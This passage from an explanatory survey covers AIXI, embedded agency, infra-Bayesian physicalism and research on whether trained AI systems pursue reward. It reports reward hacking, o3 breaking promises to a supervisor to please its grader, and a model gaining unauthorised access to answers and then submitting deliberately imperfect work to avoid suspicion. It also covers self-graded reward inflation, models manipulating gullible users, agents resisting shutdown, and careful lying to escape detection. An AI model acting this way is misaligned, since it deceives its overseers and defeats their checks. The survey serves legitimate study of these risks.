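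$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac23,$$

so the safe policy is better.

If we interpret stopping as ignorance, the ranking reverses. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation brings 1 per step. This guarantees the risky policy a total of 1. The extra 1 it gets at each step before the hypothesis stops adds 1/3, so its value is 4/3. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would be 0 forever, and the risky policy would have a value of 2/3 under both interpretations.

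Which interpretation we choose can determine what the agent does, and neither is clearly right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying. They also accept that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst.

They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future hardly affect utility. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ has a utility of $1-1/t$. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, and never pressing gives 0. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. The function isn't continuous, because even after the agent has waited a thousand steps, whether it ever presses the button still changes the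 utility by more than 0.999.

No program can compute the values of these policies exactly. Under the ignorance interpretation, a program can approach the optimal value from below if the utility function and the agent's beliefs can also be approached this way. Under the death interpretation this can fail, for instance when rewards can be negative. This advantage of the ignorance interpretation has limited practical benefit, because the known method for approximating AIXI requires only a weaker property.

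These utility functions are very general, but they are still defined on histories, not on the world. Two worlds that give the agent the same history get the same utility, however much they differ.

### A robot that should sacrifice itself

What a utility function is defined on matters when the agent could die. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot whose goal is to keep a certain person alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its body. Blocking them may be the best thing it can do, but the benefit comes after its last observation.

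Under the death interpretation, designers could give a high utility to the history that ends with the robot in the line of fire. But that history is the same whether or not the person then escapes, so its utility can only be an average over what might happen next. The designers would have to work out one of these averages for every way the robot could die.

Kosoy's essay describes several ways to handle death. The simplest is to give the agent a special observation at every step after its death and never before. All deaths then lead to the same future observations, so they are a single instrumental state and must have the same reward.

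A constant reward for dying can't make a robot's self-sacrifice depend on what the sacrifice achieves. Suppose the person's survival is worth 1, and blocking the bullets raises the chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.9. The robot blocks them only if its death is worth more than 0.2, so the designers set the reward for dying at 0.5. On another day the person is injured and has a 40% chance of surviving if the robot carries them to hospital. The robot jumps off a roof instead, because dying is worth 0.5 and carrying the person is worth only 0.4.

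The agent could also expect to become a "ghost" that keeps receiving observations of the world but can no longer affect it. An AI with a camera in a room might well predict that the video will continue after its shutdown, because that is a simple hypothesis. Different ways of dying would then lead to different observations and could have different rewards. Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour.

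A more direct method is to score hidden states. The agent's model can contain many "dead" states that look the same to the agent but have different rewards, depending on what happens to the person. This expresses the goal exactly. But the agent can't determine from any observation which of these states its death would lead to, so we can't guarantee that it will learn to sacrifice itself only when it should.

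Kosoy's last proposal adds an adviser who can act for the agent and knows which irreversible actions are worth taking. The agent learns from the adviser when a death is worthwhile, much as people may learn from their society when to risk their lives for others. Kosoy thinks one could plausibly prove a learning guarantee for this design, but leaves the proof for future work. If the adviser's behaviour indicates that the agent should shut down, the agent will help shut itself down.

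Scoring hidden states therefore makes self-sacrifice possible, but the agent needs information that its own observations can't provide. The translation problem also returns, because each hypothesis has its own hidden states and the designer has to specify which of them are states where the person is alive.

### When the agent is part of the world

A robot that can die is part of the world it acts on, whereas AIXI is separate from its environment and only exchanges actions and observations with it. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no fixed inputs and outputs, she is too small to store a complete model of her world, she can change herself,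 and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

The formula for a utility agent, $V_u(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$, can fail in Emmy's situation. Her choice is part of the world, and she may be able to predict it. If she is certain that she won't take action $a$, then $B(s\mid a)$ is zero divided by zero, and she can't use the formula to evaluate $a$.

Replacing probabilities with logical proof can make things worse. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and knows its own program. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". If the agent could prove this statement, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because in logic an "if" sentence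 is true whenever its condition is false. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem says that any statement for which the agent can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

If an agent describes the world from its own point of view, its hypotheses also need *bridge rules*, which translate particles and fields into pixels, because the laws of physics alone can't predict what its camera will record. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics stay the same, and another is that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black. A physicist would dismiss the second, but an agent like AIXI takes it seriously, because "every pixel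 is black" is a very short description in terms of its own observations.

This can undermine a utility function that refers correctly to the world. If the cleaning robot assigns some probability to the hypothesis that dirt vanishes whenever its camera image goes black, it has a reason to cover its lens, even though its utility function depends only on the room.

### Utility over computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to remove the agent's special position. Each of their hypotheses describes the whole universe and how its physical state depends on the outputs of programs. For example, the number on a calculator's screen depends on the result of the calculation.

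The agent, which knows its own source code, then looks for places where the universe runs that code. Here, a universe *runs* a program if changing the program's output would change how the universe looks. Suppose a screen shows 1 with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.1 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.8.

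The agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room by asking whether the universe would look different if the agent's program responded to a red room by raising the left hand instead of the right. If so, the universe runs the program on that input, so the agent should expect to see a red room. The towel no longer causes confusion, because a law of physics that made an exception for one camera would need a very long description of that camera in terms of particles.

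This comparison makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about what its program will do. With ordinary probabilities, the method would imply that almost every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent has a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them, much as in the ignorance interpretation of AIXI.

Defining utility on physical states is difficult because each hypothesis can describe those states in its own way. Designers could add a translation from every description into the things they value, but this would be another bridge rule. With the translation added, a hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles whenever all paperclips are red would be almost as simple as ordinary physics.

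Kosoy and Appel instead define utility on facts about computations: what programs output, and which of those outputs the physical universe depends on. To specify a diamond maximiser, designers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition and write a program that simulates that physics. A history with many diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the steps of the simulation that produce it. No one has to run the program on a computer, because real carbon atoms can carry out the same computation.

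This also allows self-sacrifice. The bodyguard's designers could define its goal by the computations that make up the person's life, which can continue after the bodyguard's program has stopped. Every agent's utility function also has the same kind of input, so it is easy to define what it means for a person and an AI to have the same goal. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that this is hard to define for agents whose goals refer to their own actions and observations.

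Designers still have to express their goal as a program. For a goal about diamonds, they have to choose a theory, because a definition based on hardness and one based on atomic structure could agree in our universe but differ in another. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a formal goal for human values could use the "theory of people" implicit in our brains, but nobody has written that theory down.

### Problems with valuing computations

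Such a utility function can't count identical copies. As Kosoy explains to Filan, a universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't, and running it 80 times makes no difference. This is because it is unclear what counts as a separate copy. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms seem to be two copies, but it is less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is also running two. Someone who thinks that two people with identical experiences matter twice as much as one can't express this view with such a function.

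A more serious difficulty is the *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more computations can never make things worse. The principle arises because the agent can learn that the universe runs a program but can never rule out that the program is running, since a closer look at the physics might reveal it somewhere. Suppose designers want the agent to prevent a computation that consists of someone suffering. An agent that prepares for the worst assumes that this computation is running no matter what the agent does, so the goal has no effect on its choices.

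For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and it would resist being shut down. If the only experiences it can have are of a red room and a green room, it must rank having both experiences at least as high as having only one, and having only one at least as high as having neither. The bodyguard can still sacrifice itself, since it values someone else's life, but it cannot consider any life worse than death.

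Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than an empty one. They suggest that their theory may be wrong, that people may not reason as it requires, or that we should accept the conclusion. They also argue that an AI with this limitation would usually serve its user well. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. It might also go wrong if it created several separate worlds, because in their construction the best world determines the score. For instance, an AI compromising between Alice and Bob might build each of them an ideal world and ignore the suffering of a version of Bob in Alice's world.

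*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing how the agent infers which programs are running. Among the possibilities consistent with a hypothesis, the new rule starts from those in which the universe runs as little computation as possible. An agent can then prefer that a computation not take place. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to harm the agent's ability to learn. They found that it would break a property of the original theory, in which a more detailed description of the physics can only narrow down which programs are running.

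They did not prove that an agent using their own version could learn the true hypothesis efficiently. They also left open how to define a goal such as making diamonds when the chosen theory of physics involves chance.

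## Do trained AI systems pursue their reward?

The arguments about AIXI and the delusion box concern an agent defined to choose each action by predicting its reward. Nobody specifies a neural network's goal in this way. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour earns reward, and any goal it acquires is a by-product, so whether trained systems seek reward is partly an empirical question.

### Reward as a training signal

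Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training usually does not produce a reward-seeker. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The presses don't strengthen thoughts about the button, because those played no part in the action. The robot may later work out what the button does. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy up. Turner thinks most people similarly avoid wireheading because they already care about other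 things, such as their dogs.

The argument mainly concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more probable when it has earned more reward than usual. Suppose the robot either tidies or presses the button, and let p be its probability of pressing. If z is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) and J is the average reward, training changes z in proportion to

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{press}}-r_{\text{tidy}}).$$

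If pressing brings 0.2 more reward than tidying, the push towards pressing is 0.05 when p is one half. When p is one in a million, the push is 250,000 times weaker. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-reward policy assume that the agent explores enough to overcome this problem. Turner argues that a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't describe it.

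Turner answers the common objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't try to maximise it. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, and that capable trained agents may care about reward to some extent, but he doubts that it will be their main goal.

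In the discussion below the essay, Christiano points out that reward and task completion rarely match exactly. Where they differ, an agent that understands its situation will earn more reward by pursuing it directly than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour pursuing reward over time. Another reader says that, for example, an assistant trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn as the brain does, replies that training may still produce a policy that scores slightly lower, because other features of the training method may favour it.

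The type of learning algorithm doesn't settle the dispute either. A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that a policy-gradient method can produce a network that internally learns and plans to get reward, and that a method that plans explicitly can produce a system that doesn't seek it. Another contributor expects more capable planners to pursue future reward more accurately, as more rational people do.

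### Can feedback penalise an interest in feedback?

Demski agrees with Turner that a reinforcement learner isn't by definition a reward seeker, but argues that feedback, though it can discourage particular acts of tampering, can't favour the intended goal over the goal of getting good feedback. If the designers start penalising the robot for pressing its own button, a robot that wants a tidy room will stop pressing it, and so will a robot that wants high reward. As with the labelled bridges, an agent that correctly models where its feedback comes from can always do at least as well as an equally capable agent that doesn't.

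Turner answers that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content. If an agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows anything about its training, that goal already produces the behaviour that earns reward, so later training is unlikely to add an interest in reward. The formula above roughly explains this, because the factor p(1 − p) is also small when p is close to 1. If the agent already takes the rewarded action 99% of the time, the push is about 25 times weaker than at even odds.

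Demski doubts, with low confidence, that the order of training examples matters this much in large neural networks, where an example may have nearly the same effect whenever it appears. Demski finds it more plausible that order has little effect in language models than in other reinforcement learners. Turner's counterexample is an agent that values diamonds, finds out about its training and switches off its own learning, so that no later feedback can change it. This shows that order can matter in principle, but only for an agent that controls its own training.

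*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some evidence on whether trained agents rank goals consistently. Brown and Young trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object. They tested 108 agents in all, using mazes that covered every pair of 24 objects. For each agent, they gave each object a single score. In about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had never required them to choose between two goals.

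Agents still preferred features of the first goal after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, such as their shape, agents favoured that feature more, and the second goal's colour much less, than they otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

These results support Turner's claim that early goals can crowd out later ones. They show that training history affects which features an agent pursues, but not that agents pursue reward or exploit a poor measure. Brown and Young measured preferences for colours and shapes, so it remains unclear whether an early goal would also crowd out an interest in reward.

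### Telling a goal from a shortcut

Agents can behave identically in training even if one pursues the intended outcome, another follows a shortcut and a third seeks reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end, so it had learned a shortcut.

If the agent had gone to the coin instead, it might have wanted either the coin or the reward. To tell these apart, we need to change what the agent believes about the reward. Suppose the coin is now halfway through the level:

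| What the agent believes earns reward | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that runs to the end | Agent that seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the coin | Takes the coin | Runs to the end | Takes the coin |
| Staying at the start | Takes the coin | Runs to the end | Stays at the start |

Only the second row separates all three agents. The reward-seeker is the only one whose behaviour changes between the rows.

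Language models also learn shortcuts. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained several on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose option A for its position instead of its correctness. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, though unevenly. The models were not exploiting a poor measure, because the reward tracked correctness accurately. Nor were they pursuing reward, because a model that kept choosing A after the correct answer moved would lose reward.

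### Models that act on what their grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports the most direct test so far. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

The simplest test would be to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, a model followed the user's preference instead of the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice. It was still pursuing reward, although it appeared to be ignoring the grader.

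Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by training two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these are reversed. Each copy then gets a coding task that it can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

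| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise less often in the second case, where the leadership prefers completion, than in the first, and it often explained the choice in its written reasoning. A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second case.

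Højmark and colleagues tested whether more training simply made the model more responsive to anything it learned from documents, using arbitrary preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though this trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When two other authorities disagreed, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed comparatively little.

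They also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model with publicly available weights. Changing the ordinary version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that had learned to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. Training a model to exploit a poor measure may also make its behaviour depend more on the grader's preferences in general.

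This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can train models to pursue the reward signal, at least in tasks that resemble training. The o3 figures do not describe the released model, which had further training. They also don't show that a model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition includes a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Following a grader's preferences also doesn't involve tampering with the grader.

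The results make Demski's difficulty more concrete. Designers usually correct a shortcut by adding training cases where it fails, as with the unbiased questions. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well on the new cases too. Training may then improve its predictions about the grader without changing its goal.

A model's written reasoning gives weaker evidence. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading their reasoning alone would miss some of the behaviour. A model can also mention its grader without acting on it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses requests in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model records separately whether the first model, in its reasoning, mentions the grader, gives the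 grader as a reason to comply, or suspects a test. Of these, only giving the grader as a reason to comply suggests that the model is pursuing the reward signal.

Højmark and colleagues also discuss Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their work to it, which suggests they were pursuing the grader's approval. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This model exploited a leak in the measurement but was willing to give up some of its score to avoid detection, which simple maximisation of the immediate score would not explain.

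### Models that grade themselves or please their users

A model can learn to control its reward without having reward as its goal, as Africa and Ting's self-grading models did. When Llama-3.1-8B's own grades determined its reward for summarising news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed around 0.05. When an outside score determined the reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

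The low accuracy isn't surprising, because the reward no longer depended on the summary. The grade was part of the model's output, so training made high grades more probable, as it would any other rewarded output. This didn't require the model to have any information about the reward. A second model, Mistral-7B, reached 0.75 accuracy on simple arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to do the task and to control its reward.

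In the experiment, models exploited a measure that they controlled, but this does not establish whether they were pursuing the reward. One could test this by making a trained model believe that low grades now earn reward. A reward-seeker would start giving itself low grades without further training, while a model that had only learned to write high grades would keep writing them. Africa and Ting caution that raising a grade is a very simple form of interference.

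User feedback can be a poor measure even when the model has no direct control over it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some users had backgrounds that implied they were gullible, and they gave positive feedback when they shouldn't have. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the models learned to single them out. The models exploited a poor measure, and they may also have influenced the users who gave the feedback. But a learned habit of responding differently to signs of gullibility could explain this, so the result doesn't establish that the models were seeking reward itself.

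### Agents that can satisfy their own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on tampering. In a 2024 experiment, language models trained on tasks with exploitable scoring sometimes later tampered with their own reward. In an older experiment, agents rewarded for surprising observations learned much more slowly when they could change the channel on a television. In most of this earlier work, exploiting the reward was also the best way to maximise it, and Metoyer tests cases where it isn't.

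The agent moves around a small grid, where it has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it gets an internal reward for satisfying three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need $h_k$ is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows until the agent satisfies it. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squared needs at step $t$, the internal reward for that step is $D_t-D_{t+1}$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

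$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 3\times 0.5^2=0.75.$$

The agent can also take a reset action that sets all its needs to zero, which earns all of the remaining $D_t$ at once. It can do this any number of times, but its internal reward for the episode cannot exceed 0.75. If it also solves the task, it can earn at least 1.46 in total on every layout that Metoyer checked. To maximise its reward, the agent should therefore reset its needs once or twice and still reach the goal.

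The trained agents did much worse. With the reset action, 2 of 80 runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs learned with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. In a later check on the first task, the agents with the reset action typically earned about 0.7 per episode, less than half of what they could have earned by solving it.

These agents were therefore not pursuing their reward effectively. Their actions stayed close to random, and they used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent that acts completely at random. The reset seems to have prevented them from learning. One likely reason is that once the needs are at zero, picking up the key or opening the door earns little or nothing, so the internal reward no longer guides the agent towards the goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because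 in one comparison agents with no internal reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the internal reward and the reset solved it in 1 of 20.

Penalising the agent 0.1 for each reset solved the problem. All 20 runs learned the task, although more slowly than without the reset action. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 did.

In a companion paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an automated search to find internal rewards that helped agents learn. With one of the selected rewards, 20 of 20 runs solved the key-and-door task when agents had no reset action, but only 4 of 20 did when they had one. The search had never included the reset action, so it could not favour rewards that would withstand it.

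Here too, the evidence that the agents pursue the signal is weak. Agents with the reset collected an average internal reward of 0.637 per episode, close to the maximum of 0.640, but agents without it already collected 0.592. In the last tenth of training, agents with the reset used it on 7.9% of steps, less often than random agents would. Metoyer had decided beforehand to label the result "wireheading-like" if these agents did worse than agents with only the task reward and used the reset more than once per episode. The result met both conditions, but Metoyer considers the second weak because an agent acting at random in a long episode would also meet it. Both papers show that an opportunity to tamper can ruin learning even when the agent never comes to pursue its reward.

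### Does the reward function decide which goals form?

If reward shapes an agent's goals without automatically becoming one of them, designers might look for reward functions that produce the goals they want, as Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design*. Byrnes considers agents that judge plans with a learned *value function*, which the reward function corrects after the agent acts.

A person's reward function and value function can disagree. Someone may refuse an addictive drug that would feel good because, although their reward function assigns it a high reward, their value function assigns it a low value and determines the choice. People with addictions sometimes also take medication that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is good for the person, but a designer would worry about an AI that protected its current goals in the same way.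 If the AI planned to edit its reward function or escape, correcting it afterwards would be too late.

Byrnes therefore agrees with Turner that a trained agent need not pursue its reward. But Byrnes expects continued training to bring the agent's goals closer to the reward function, including its mistakes, until the agent exploits them or wireheads. Stopping the training of its goals early would avoid this, but the agent would keep whatever goals it had formed by that point. Byrnes offers no solution to this trade-off.

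Byrnes is mainly concerned about what he calls *behaviourist* reward functions, which depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its effects. Almost all the reward functions in the research literature are of this kind. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Suppose each lie adds 1 to an agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 10. If the grader catches 90% of clumsy lies but only 5% of careful ones, a clumsy lie changes the agent's reward by −8 on average and a careful one by +0.5. Training will then discourage clumsy lies and encourage careful ones. Byrnes expects this to lead eventually to an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for opportunities to seize power.

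Human social instincts may work differently. According to Byrnes, they respond partly to what a person is thinking, so we can feel good by imagining a friend's approval. This might explain why most people behave decently even when nobody is watching. Byrnes, for example, would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea, even if nobody would know. An AI's reward function might similarly take the system's internal activity as an input.

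Christiano, in the discussion of Turner's essay, considers the human evidence for this proposal weak, because brains do much more than search for behaviour that brings reward. People's fear of death and their hopes for their children, for example, don't look like simple products of reward learning. Byrnes replies that the reward function has an outsized influence on people's goals, though it isn't the only influence. The maze experiments also count against a strong version of the proposal, since agents trained on the same two reward functions in different orders ended up with different preferences.

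A reward function that reads an agent's thoughts would face the same problems as one based on the agent's beliefs, because it could misread the agent's internal states, especially as training changes them.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to existing systems. Byrnes mainly discusses a brain-like AI that nobody has built yet, and extends the argument to future language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. The o3 results fit the prediction that more reinforcement learning brings a model's behaviour closer to what its grader rewards. But they don't compare behaviourist reward functions with ones that respond to a model's thoughts, so they don't show whether Byrnes's alternative would produce better goals.
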